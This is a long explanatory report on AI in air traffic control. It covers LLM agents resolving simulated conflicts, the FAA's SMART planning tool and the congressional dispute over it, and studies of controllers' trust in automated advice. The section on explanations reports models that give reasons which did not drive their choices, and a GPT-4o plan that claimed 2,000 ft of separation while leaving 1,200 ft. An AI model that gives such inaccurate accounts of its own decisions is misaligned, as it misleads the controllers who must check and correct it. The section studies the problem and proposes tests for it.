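The models had no radar picture, live weather or traffic list. A human with only the pilot's words would also have had to guess at some of the replies, so the low scores don't measure what a properly connected system could do. When the researchers added the real controller's earlier replies, which mentioned wind and pressure settings, to the conversation, the models began to include such figures in their own replies but made up the values.

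Long instructions made the models' responses worse. With the most detailed of five prompts, models answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. The pilot's side of the experiment was a fixed transcript, so the pilot could not ask again as a real one would have. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should stay outside the control loop. They suggest using the models in training simulators, to draft routine transmissions for a human controller, and to screen recordings.

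### The Delft experiment with 120 conflicts

In 2024, Andriuškevičius and Sun gave language models direct control of aircraft in the BlueSky simulator (*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*). They tested GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3 as agents, meaning they could choose and use software tools as well as write text. One tool lists each aircraft's position, heading, speed and altitude. Another lists the pairs in conflict and the time left before they come too close. The remaining tools send a command, monitor traffic for a set time, and search a memory of past cases.

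In one example with three aircraft on converging paths, the agent looks up the traffic and turns one aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees. It checks again, finds that a conflict remains, and has a second aircraft descend 2,000 feet. It stops after another check finds no conflicts.

The agent's memory is a searchable store of past conflicts. After each conflict, software sorts the agent's commands into those that removed at least one conflict and those that didn't. The language model then describes the situation and explains why each command did or didn't help. When a new conflict comes up, the search filters for cases with the same number of aircraft and the same geometry, then returns the one with the most similar description.

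Andriuškevičius and Sun also tried splitting the job among three agents, with one to plan, one to send the commands and one to check the result. They wrote 120 scenarios, 40 each with two, three and four aircraft. The aircraft converged head-on, at right angles, on close parallel tracks or at a common point, and would collide if nobody acted.

| Set-up | Collisions | Too close, no collision | Solved, of 120 |
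|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| GPT-4o, one agent with memory | 0 | 1 | 119 |
| GPT-4o, three agents (with or without memory) | 4 | 0 | 116 |
| Llama 3, one agent | 13 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama 3, one agent with memory | 6 | 23 | 91 |
| Llama 3, three agents (with or without memory) | 2 | 3 | 115 |

This result was striking for 2024 because an off-the-shelf model solved most of the conflicts without special training, and a much weaker one did nearly as well when it could divide the work.

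The best result, 119 with memory, needs more caution than the others because the memory may have come from the test scenarios. Andriuškevičius and Sun report that it held 110 documents "out of a possible 120", and there were 120 test scenarios. They describe no separate set of practice conflicts. If the documents came from the test scenarios, the agent could often look up a solution to the conflict it was facing. The 119 would then partly measure how well the search worked, and the 112 without memory would be the better guide to new conflicts.

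After the main test, the researchers improved the prompts and reran only the scenarios that had failed. Single-agent GPT-4o then solved all of them, with and without memory. Because the researchers didn't rerun the scenarios that had already succeeded, nobody knows whether the new prompts would have made any of those fail. Model output is also partly random, so a few failures might have gone away on a second attempt with the old prompts. For Llama 3 with three agents and no memory, failures fell from five to four, but all four were collisions, up from two.

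### Why 119 out of 120 is not enough

One failure in 120 is a failure rate of 0.8%. The true rate could be quite different, because another 120 conflicts of the same kind might have produced no failures or four. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. Its upper end is the failure rate p at which an experiment would have only a 2.5% chance of producing one failure or none:

(1 − p)^120 + 120 × p × (1 − p)^119 = 0.025

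The solution is about 0.046, so the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.6%, or one conflict in 22. In a sector with 20 conflicts a day that needed action, the agent would fail about once every six days at a rate of 0.8%, and almost every day at 4.6%.

The calculation favors the agent. It assumes that the researchers picked the set-up in advance, but 119 is the best of eight results, and picking the best of several tends to overstate the agent's performance. It also assumes that the memory gave the agent no unfair help.

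More tests would narrow the interval. An agent would have to solve about 30,000 independent conflicts without failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. A simulator can generate that many, but if they all resemble the original 120, the result will still apply only to conflicts like those.

The scenarios left out much of a controller's work. Every scenario contained a conflict, so the experiment never tested whether the agent would leave safe traffic alone. An agent that moves aircraft unnecessarily can create conflicts. The agent succeeded if the aircraft stayed apart, and Xue and colleagues point out that the paper gives little information about how much extra distance they flew. In the thesis version, which has the same title, Andriuskevicius (2024) envisages an agent that watches the traffic around the clock and speaks to pilots by radio. The agent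 in the experiment received one ready-made conflict at a time and sent its commands straight to the simulator, so there was no risk of a pilot mishearing them.

Speed was another obstacle. On the university's own computers, Llama 3 would have needed more than ten minutes to handle a four-aircraft case, which was too slow for imminent conflicts, so the experiment relied on a much faster commercial service.

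### When the reason given is not the real reason

Andriuškevičius and Sun consider the agents' explanations their most important result. Earlier systems could propose a manoeuvre but not explain it, which made controllers reluctant to trust them. A language model can generate an explanation that sounds like a controller's, for example that it descended one aircraft to pass below another.

The paper includes a clearly bad explanation from Llama 3, which planned to leave two aircraft 500 feet apart and described this as "more than the required 2,000 ft". The researchers attribute this to the limits of that model, but a GPT-4o plan elsewhere in the paper has a similar fault. It puts one aircraft at 26,200 feet and another at 25,000, a difference of 1,200 feet, yet claims at least 2,000 feet between all aircraft in conflict. The researchers use this plan to show that the agent that sends commands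 had skipped two instructions to maintain altitude, and they don't comment on the arithmetic.

Simple subtraction is enough to catch those two errors. It is much harder to detect a reason that is true but played no part in the decision. An LLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing likely next words. It has no record of the calculations that led it to "descend", so when someone asks why, it produces a reason that fits the manoeuvre. That reason may be what led to the decision, but nothing in the process guarantees it.

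For example, software labelled each command in the agent's memory as helpful or unhelpful before the language model wrote a reason for the label. The model was explaining a result it had been given, and its reason then became guidance for later conflicts.

Asking for the reason before the command helps somewhat, because the reasoning is then part of the model's input when it chooses the command, but the model can still choose for a different reason. Andriuškevičius and Sun found that the agents preferred altitude changes even where a turn would have been easier, and that the Llama agents sometimes copied a remembered solution without considering the current traffic. An agent that chooses a descent because of such a preference can still write an explanation based on the geometry of the current conflict.

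Researchers can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the agent says that it sent flight A down because flight B was climbing. The researcher reruns the scenario with flight B in level flight, keeping the conflict otherwise as similar as possible. If the agent still sends flight A down but gives a new reason, the climb probably wasn't decisive the first time. Removing the remembered case would also show how much the agent depended on it. Each version needs several runs because the output varies randomly. The Delft paper reports no tests of this kind.

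A language model's explanation for a command can be useful even if it is not the real reason for the command, provided that it contains claims someone can check. Software can verify a claim such as "FLIGHT2 will pass 2,000 feet below FLIGHT1" before the command goes out, but "This is the safest option" cannot be checked in this way. However, a fluent explanation could make a controller less likely to check, and only experiments with real controllers can measure that effect.

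### The case for going further

The Delft results are two years old, and models have improved since then. On Chang and colleagues' consequence-weighted test, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 0.541 and the older GPT-4o-mini 0.338. That test measures understanding of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models solve conflicts.

Specialised training may also help. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) tested models on keeping small drones apart in BlueSky. The original model had many near-collisions, and training it on decisions labelled by people gave the best overall results. The original model's flight times were shorter mainly because near-collisions ended its flights early.

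The most promising addition is a separate conflict checker, ordinary software that calculates where the aircraft will go and blocks any command that would bring two of them too close. It would have rejected both plans with faulty arithmetic. If the model proposes a bad manoeuvre in 1% of conflicts, and the checker misses 1% of those because the two fail independently, a bad command gets through in one conflict in 10,000.

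The model and the checker may well not fail independently, because both use the same flight data and a wrong altitude could mislead both. Blocking a bad command also leaves the conflict unresolved, with less time to resolve it. The system would need a fallback, and a controller who has been watching the agent work may not be ready to take over within a minute.

A new experiment would have to fix the prompts and memory in advance and use conflicts the agent has never seen. It should include ordinary traffic that needs no action, aircraft that respond late or incorrectly, and faulty data. Results should list failures by severity, because a collision is far more serious than a brief loss of the required spacing. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) points to a further step of testing AI agents with people involved and under a regulated assessment framework.

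The experiment would also need to compare the language model with a conventional program, because software that can check a manoeuvre can also try a few hundred and pick the best safe one. In NASA's tests, the plain neural network did at least as well as GPT-2. A language model might still be useful for taking account of requests in plain English, such as keeping a flight with a sick passenger on the shortest route, but none of these experiments tested that.

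## The FAA's SMART planning tool: deployment and dispute in 2026

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is an AI planning tool that the FAA began using in September 2026. It has already changed the routes of real flights, whereas the agents in the Delft experiment moved only simulated aircraft. The software predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and suggests other routes and departure times, and people decide whether to use them. On 10 November the FAA extended it from the Washington area to the whole country. Three days later a telecommunications failure halted departures nationwide. Officials say SMART was not involved. Members of Congress want to know how the FAA tested the tool, and some fear it will hallucinate.

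### What SMART takes in and what it suggests

SMART runs in the cloud and combines about 200 data streams. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and operational constraints as the main inputs. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* also lists controller staffing. The software uses these inputs to predict traffic flows, show planners where bottlenecks will form, and recommend routes and departure times. It updates its forecasts and recommendations through the day.

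Storms are the clearest case for such a tool. The government says the FAA now closes off bad weather in large rectangular boxes, according to NewsChannel 5, a Nashville television station. But storms have irregular shapes and sometimes leave gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. Suppose a box covers the direct route into Reagan National Airport in Washington all afternoon. If SMART predicts that the eastern side of the box will stay clear until 4 p.m., it can suggest that flights due before then keep a shorter route.

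The supplier, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), already sells a similar tool, Flyways AI, which dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers use. Their experience is encouraging but limited evidence for the FAA's tool, because an airline dispatcher plans one company's flights, while the FAA has to deal with several companies that want the same gap in a storm. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, an NPR radio interview, ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, compares the FAA's tool to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead.

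SMART is part of a larger purchase, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes it as "an enhancement within FMDS". FMDS will use flight plans, schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate traffic and capacity, and managers at the Command Center will use it to adjust schedules and routes. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that FMDS will replace the FAA's existing Traffic Flow Management System.

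SMART has gone into use before the rest of FMDS, the system it belongs to. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency had picked SMART out of the FMDS project as a part it could test with airlines while it developed the rest, according to MeriTalk. Officials now assure the public that SMART is separate from the systems controllers use. That may remain true of the controllers' displays, but under the contract SMART will become part of the main software for national flow management.

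### No evidence of a generative model

No public source shows that SMART contains a generative model. The FAA calls it predictive AI, and its fact sheet describes forecasts and planning recommendations but does not mention text generation. The most explicit source, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026), classes it as predictive AI and machine learning "rather than generative AI". Buckendorf told NPR that "the AI does the math". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to a Reuters story carried by CNA.

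This is good evidence of the tool's purpose but weaker evidence of how it works. Davis gives no source for the classification, and the fact sheet and contract announcement give no model type, training data or error rate. MeriTalk also lists "air traffic control communications" among the inputs. If that means radio speech, the tool would need speech recognition software to transcribe it, and such software makes mistakes, as the Delft thesis on controllers' commands found. Transcription software would still be very different from a chatbot that briefs traffic managers.

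The hallucination charge comes from a 13 October letter in which 23 House Democrats warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". They gave no example, and public evidence does not prove the charge. NewsChannel 5 repeats the worry, noting that even the most advanced models hallucinate. That applies to models that generate text, and nobody has shown that SMART uses one.

The lawmakers' underlying question is still reasonable, because a forecast can be wrong without being a hallucination. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told NewsChannel 5 that the FAA needs a way to verify what the tool produces, so that controllers don't receive wrong information. His concern applies to either kind of model.

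### How a forecasting tool can mislead a planner

Late or missing data is the most ordinary source of error. Suppose each of 200 data streams is correct and current 99.9% of the time, and that they fail independently. The chance that all of them are right at a given moment is

0.999^200 ≈ 0.82

so at least one stream would be wrong about 18% of the time. Most such faults would make no difference to a particular flight. But an out-of-date runway closure could distort every forecast for an airport, and the screen might look normal.

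The forecast can also be wrong even when its data is correct. Bedford told the House subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture reflected, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He offered this as a case where SMART's predictions could have helped, but it also shows what happens when planners rely on a wrong forecast.

Using the gaps in storms makes that kind of mistake more serious. A large rectangular box wastes airspace but leaves a margin for error. Suppose SMART predicts that a gap will stay open from 3 to 4 p.m. and planners send 12 flights through it at even intervals. If the gap closes at 3:30, six of those flights need another route, and some are already in the air. Controllers must turn the airborne flights at short notice in airspace that the storm has made smaller.

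A route that saves time for one flight can help overload a sector it crosses. Buckendorf says that ASI looks for the optimal path for every flight across the country. Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour and 38 are already expected. If six more flights each save ten minutes by crossing it, the airlines save an hour of flying time in total, but the controller has to handle 44 aircraft. A tool that forecasts demand should detect the excess. Whether it then forgoes the time savings depends on how it weighs fuel and time against workload, which the FAA's fact sheet does not explain.

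Checking the forecasts becomes harder once people act on them. Suppose SMART predicts 48 flights in one sector, a traffic manager reroutes ten, and 38 arrive. Comparing the forecast with the actual traffic would show an error of ten, even if the forecast was correct. The FAA can avoid this by storing each forecast with the action that followed, and by measuring accuracy on forecasts that nobody acted on. However, that sample would underrepresent the predictions that worry managers most, because those are the ones they act on.

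### Who reviews a recommendation, and who can reject it

A recommendation starts at a SMART operations center near Washington, which Davis reports is staffed around the clock. According to the FAA's account, summarised by Nelson in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, specialists there validate the data and pass recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities that handle the airspace in question, where local leadership approves or rejects them.

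For a flight from Florida to Washington, the center might notice a gap in the weather and propose a shorter route. The Command Center would see the proposal alongside its plans for the rest of the country. The facility would decide last, which is sensible because its staff would know local details that neither office does, such as that two of the controllers on duty are trainees.

Accounts differ slightly on who decides whether to accept SMART's recommendations. NewsChannel 5 reports that the Command Center relays them to air traffic controllers "for consideration". UA.News' *FAA expands SMART AI tool to 22 US air traffic centers* (2026), which summarises a report by the aviation site AeroTime, says local managers make the final decision. The FAA's own wording supports the second version. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the agency as saying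 that "local leadership" can "accept or pass on" the suggestions. A controller who is handling a dozen aircraft cannot also assess a proposal for later that day.

The FAA has reported 180 reroutes but not how many suggestions SMART made, so it is unknown how often local leaders reject its suggestions. The offices' combined acceptance rate would be 90% if SMART made 200 suggestions, but 10% if it made 1,800. Even a known rate would be hard to interpret, because 90% could reflect good advice or careless review. In a letter of 24 November, House Democrats asked the FAA how it measures the reliability and use of the recommendations, which would cover rejections.

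Review by three offices may not provide three independent checks. If each office independently caught 70% of bad recommendations, 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would pass all three. But if all three relied on the same SMART display, a fault in it would mislead them together, and the share could approach 30%. Each office may also assume that another has checked carefully, and experiments on automated advice give reason to take that possibility seriously.

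Some suggestions may instead reach local facilities through airlines. Bedford told the House subcommittee that the FAA is validating SMART with airlines, to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. An airline can file a suggested route, and the local facility would presumably receive it as an ordinary flight plan. The FAA's public description of the review does not make clear whether the three offices examine these routes first.

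### From contract to national use in under five months

The project was public by May. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one of three companies then involved as saying that the effort is not focused on "safety critical functions". In mid-June, FAA adviser Steve Fulton promised a "bounded introduction" in September, limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. At that point the FAA had not announced a supplier and still had to define key functions, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026).

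The contract followed on 22 June, which left ASI and the FAA three months to prepare for live use. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reports that the contract covers both SMART and FMDS and is worth $875 million over 12 years.

Airlines had doubts about the pace. Jalopnik quotes Fulton as saying operators were telling the FAA "You're going too fast", which he called unusual for the industry. *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on a discussion site, excerpts a Politico report of 18 September that describes weeks of confusion over the FAA's vague plans. The confusion eased in the final week, after the agency settled on a more modest rollout.

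Airlines also had commercial reasons to worry. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that Bedford had told a Senate hearing that the FAA should manage traffic itself and not rely on airlines "to simply schedule however they want". An airline that welcomes a shorter route round a storm may still object strongly when the same software recommends moving its 8 a.m. departure to 8:40. PhocusWire, a travel industry site, says that winning airline support may be difficult, especially if the FAA starts to cut flights in advance.

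By the launch, the airlines' public statements were favorable. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, on its potential to reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and Ed Bastian of Delta on the airline's part in developing it. Airlines for America, the trade association for large carriers, called it one of the FAA's boldest initiatives in decades. These statements describe what SMART could do, because it had no track record on launch day.

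The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Duffy told travellers not to expect a difference by Christmas, saying "We slow roll this," and looked ahead to the following summer. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 en route centers, which handle high-altitude traffic.

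### The ground stop of 13 November

On Friday 13 November the FAA stopped departures across the United States for four to five hours. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

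Bedford gave Congress this account of the cause, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 21 October a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor tried again on 13 November. A fault in the main fibre-optic line made the connection unstable, and the technician forced the change through. Signals then flooded a backup copper line and the network shut down.

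L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. Duffy told senators on 2 December that the equipment was sound and that the contractor had misconfigured it. He also said L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

AVweb reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor to the failure because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. ASI also denied any link. The FAA's reason isn't conclusive, because software can also burden a network by drawing data from it. The accounts that blame routers are more persuasive. L3Harris had a strong interest in blaming another company's software but blamed routers instead, and the first failed installation came 20 days before SMART went national. The logs could provide an independent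 check. For now, nothing public connects SMART to the failure apart from the timing.

The denials did confuse the question of how far SMART was in use:

- At the launch in September, Bedford said that "we are now making those subtle trajectory changes" and sending weather advisories to the Command Center.
- On 10 November the FAA said that it would now use SMART in the airspace of all 22 centers.
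- After the ground stop, Duffy said that SMART "is not even plugged in", according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.
- On 1 December, Bedford described the FAA as validating SMART with airlines.

Duffy may have meant that no cable or data link runs from SMART to the controllers' systems. If so, all four statements can be true, because staff can read a recommendation on one screen and pass it on by other means. But a passenger who heard "not even plugged in" would reasonably conclude that SMART was not affecting flights, although the FAA had claimed three days before the outage that SMART had rerouted 180 of them.

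SMART is "not safety-critical" only in the sense that it issues no instructions to aircraft. Officials claim that it will reduce stress on controllers and prevent conflicts. If they are right, bad recommendations can also increase that stress and make conflicts more likely.

### What 180 reroutes amount to

The FAA's main evidence of benefit is that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. From 21 September to 10 November is 50 days, so

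180 flights / 50 days = 3.6 flights a day

180 × 10 minutes = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours in total

180 × 80 gallons = 14,400 gallons

SMART saved an average of 36 minutes of flying a day over the period. The trial was cautious, and the figures leave out any benefit from the weather advisories. Moving one flight out of a crowded sector can also spare others a delay. But a saving of this size in some of the country's busiest airspace cannot show that SMART will slash delays nationally, as Duffy has promised.

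The FAA's best single example was a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes, according to NewsChannel 5. That route runs west across the Gulf, far from Washington, where the FAA said it was testing the tool. SMART may already have been used to advise on flights elsewhere before 10 November, or someone may have written Dallas instead of Dulles, one of the three airports in the trial.

A saving also has to be measured against a baseline, and none of the published accounts of the figures gives one. A flight that took 110 minutes saved ten only if it would otherwise have taken 120. The FAA could get the 120 from the original flight plan, from similar flights that kept the old route, or from SMART's own prediction, and each would give a different answer. SMART saved no time on a flight if traffic managers would have found the same reroute without it.

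If the saving is calculated from predicted flight times, choosing the route with the shortest predicted time exaggerates it. Suppose SMART compares ten alternatives that would all take as long as the original route, and its predicted times have random errors with a standard deviation of five minutes. The alternative with the shortest predicted time will appear to save 7.7 minutes on average, though it saves nothing. The FAA may have used actual flight times, which would avoid this particular error, but this is unclear from the reports of its claim.

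Rejected suggestions are missing as well. They would show whether local leaders turned down poor ideas or good ones. Some would also provide a natural comparison, because the flights kept their original routes, but the comparison would be biased if leaders rejected suggestions mainly on difficult days.

A small random trial would avoid the bias. Because SMART's advice is optional, the FAA could use a random half of the suggestions that the reviewers had approved. With 90 flights in each group, and flight times that vary around the plan with a standard deviation of 15 minutes (an invented but plausible figure), the FAA could measure the average saving to within about 4.4 minutes either way. The number of flights it reported would have been enough to confirm or refute a ten-minute saving.

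Bedford's example of a storm is weak evidence for the same reason. He said that SMART's weather data could have helped planners find routes around the storm for the 19 flights that diverted. To support that claim, the FAA would need to show what SMART had predicted before the storm arrived and whether the alternative routes had room for 19 more aircraft.

### The dispute over testing and training

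Criticism began on launch day, when Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for SMART's immediate suspension. Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reports that he said he had learned the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them before the launch. A conversation with Bedford relieved some of his worries, but he signed a 9 October letter in which more than two dozen House Democrats asked for a pause. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes them as saying they had heard that frontline staff learned of the launch days ahead "or not at all".

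In that letter, the lawmakers also asked for details of an initial 90-day evaluation, the standards SMART must meet before further deployment, and the person responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*. They asked a month before the national expansion, and the FAA did not answer their questions about safety testing and staff training in its announcement of the expansion.

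On 13 October House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments for SMART and FMDS, and whether the agency had measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability. They also questioned why the trial began in the capital's congested airspace instead of somewhere simpler.

In a sharper letter on 24 November, 24 lawmakers led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, objected that the FAA had expanded a "largely untested system" on day 50 of a planned 90-day validation. They asked for the data behind the decision and an explanation of what would happen if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

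Nobody has publicly proved the retaliation, but the allegation matters because the safeguard officials mention most often depends on local staff feeling free to reject SMART's advice. A manager who has seen a colleague punished for questioning the tool may reject its suggestions less often, despite still having the formal right to do so.

The two sides may be describing the training of different people. Transportation officials told reporters that phased testing, employee training and assessments came before the expansion. The FAA could have trained its planners well and most controllers hardly at all, since someone who never opens SMART may not need a course in using it. Training matters most for local managers because they make the final decision, and the FAA has not said publicly how many of them it trained or for how long.

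The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, has taken a narrower position than some of its political allies. It said in September that it had not been involved in the "design, testing, or implementation" of SMART and so could not judge the effect on its members. Nelson points out that the FAA may still have tested the tool. However, the agency launched it without drawing on the union's knowledge of how such plans work out on a busy shift.

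At the hearing on 1 December, Bedford defended SMART by saying that it runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, that controllers keep authority over separation, and that a safety officer works within the project. He said the FAA expanded SMART because aviation stakeholders wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. Larsen answered that if SMART left controllers' work unchanged, the labour groups would be confirming it, but "we are hearing the opposite".

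The request for more routes has some merit, because a wider trial gathers evidence faster and covers more kinds of traffic. At 3.6 reroutes a day, the remaining 40 days in Washington would have added only about 144 flights, all in one region's weather. But the request doesn't explain why the FAA expanded to all 22 centers at once. Expanding to two or three would have given the airlines new routes and left other regions as a comparison.

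It does not replace a benchmark either. Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia pressed Bedford for the measures that would show SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned the safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems but named no specific benchmarks. The FAA may have some internally, but unless it set them before 10 November, it cannot show that the Washington results met a standard, because almost any result can look adequate to people who choose the standard afterwards.

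The dispute also concerns future staffing. In May the FAA cut its 2028 target for controllers by more than 2,000, to 12,563, citing better technology among its reasons. PhocusWire reports the objection that the agency should have waited until the technology was proven. Dave Riley, a retired controller who calls SMART "a step in the right direction", doubts that it will do much about the existing shortage. If the FAA hires fewer people because it expects smoother traffic, and that doesn't happen, controllers will have more work than planned.

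The lawmakers had asked for answers by 30 November, the day before the hearing. MeriTalk's report of the hearing mentions neither a written reply from the FAA nor a GAO decision on the audit. In September, GAO had criticised the wider modernisation programme for lacking a reliable estimate of its full cost and an integrated schedule for its first phase. Duffy disputed those findings before the Senate and promised both documents within the week. The 90 days the FAA originally set aside to validate SMART run until 20 December.

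## Experiments on how controllers judge automated advice

The FAA's main answer to worries about SMART is that local leaders can reject its recommendations. ChatATC's designers also leave the final decision to a person. Both safeguards work only if the person deciding notices when the advice is wrong. Researchers studied how controllers respond to automated advice long before language models existed, mostly using software that predicts or resolves conflicts between aircraft.

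People can trust automated advice too much or too little. Trusting it too much is called automation bias, and it takes two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as accepting 34 arrivals an hour for an airport that can take only 28. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less because it usually works. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both automation bias and complacency by how people divide their attention. For example, a traffic manager with five things to watch will look least at the one that has never caused trouble.

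The opposite error is to reject good advice, which researchers call disuse. False alarms often cause disuse, according to the literature summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security. A manager who has dismissed nine pointless warnings may also dismiss a tenth that is real. Telling staff to be more suspicious reduces automation bias but can increase disuse, so the aim is to match their trust to the tool's reliability.

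### When a conflict aid fails

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. In the first experiment, a reliable automated aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

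The controllers were experienced and could do the task by hand, but they did not fully make up for the aid's failure. This is probably because an aid saves effort by letting controllers scan the traffic less, so they have looked less carefully when it fails. However, the finding concerns a single conflict, so it does not establish how often controllers miss an aid's errors in general.

An imperfect aid can still be worth having. Suppose that controllers working by hand miss 5 conflicts in 100. An aid flags 98 of the 100, and controllers who use it miss 1% of the flagged conflicts and half of the other two. They then miss about two in total instead of five, but half of those misses come from the 2% of conflicts that the aid can't detect. If those conflicts have something in common, such as aircraft with faulty altitude data, controllers have become worse at catching a type of conflict that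 the aid can't catch for them.

### Controllers who turned down their own solutions

The European project MUFASA was concerned with disuse of automation. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) recorded how 16 professional controllers solved conflicts, then replayed those solutions disguised as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted advice in their own style more often than advice in a different style, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. They still rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases.

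Controllers may reject automated advice because their own choices vary, rather than because they are prejudiced against machines. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, presented in 2015) describes a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers. Each controller solved the same conflict four times by hand, with the repeats hidden among other scenarios. Two aircraft were on crossing tracks at the same height, and the controller could turn one to pass behind or in front of the other. Seven controllers always chose behind, four always chose in front, and three did each twice. Someone who varies this much may reject one of their own earlier solutions because another looks better that day. Both can be safe, so such a rejection isn't really a mistake.

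To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and the rest from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, which left almost no rejections to compare. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" solutions about 7% safer and 19% closer to their own approach, although the solutions were identical, but these differences are small and the sample was too.

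Some participants also reported accepting suggestions that they disagreed with. The 95% acceptance rate could reflect agreement, indifference or politeness. It is not clear evidence of automation bias, because the researchers had told everyone that each suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. A controller could therefore accept a clumsy solution at little risk, and the experiment included no dangerous advice for anyone to catch.

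The other nine participants were trainees. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in another style, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) also describes nine trainees and reports no significant effect of style. The two papers appear to cover the same people, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

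### MAHALO: personal advice and fuller displays

MAHALO, a later SESAR project, used machine learning to produce the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports usable data from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that handled the routine traffic and suggested a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. Some suggestions imitated the individual controller, some followed the habits of the whole group, and some came from an optimising program that did not take controllers' preferences into account.

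Controllers did not consistently agree most with the personal advice. The Italian controllers agreed most with the optimised advice on one of the two test conflicts, while the Swedish controllers agreed with it least on the other. In Italy, the optimising program acted early and aimed for the aircraft to pass about 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it acted late and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers responded better when the distance was close to the one they would have chosen. The personal advice was also rough, because the team had only six examples of how each controller solved a given conflict, and most controllers' solutions varied.

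The team also varied how much information the display showed. The simplest version showed only a line for the suggested heading. The second added a diagram of the headings that other aircraft blocked, and the third also added a written explanation that included the intended distance. Showing more information had no significant overall effect, and the trend was negative. Controllers whose own margins differed from the program's tended to become less favorable as the display showed more. On one Italian conflict with the written explanation, controllers with similar margins typically left the intended distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 miles.

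The MAHALO researchers had expected fuller displays to make controllers more favorable, and an organisation that measured success by acceptance would have preferred the line with no explanation. But the researchers don't regard the result as a failure. They argue that an explanation should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, even if this lowers acceptance. A controller who learns that a suggestion leaves 10.5 miles of separation, and who thinks 7 is enough, has good reason to alter it.

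MAHALO has some of the same limits as the earlier work. The paper describes no trials with deliberately unsafe advice, and it makes many comparisons between small groups, so some of the differences it reports may be due to chance.

### What carries over to plans and text

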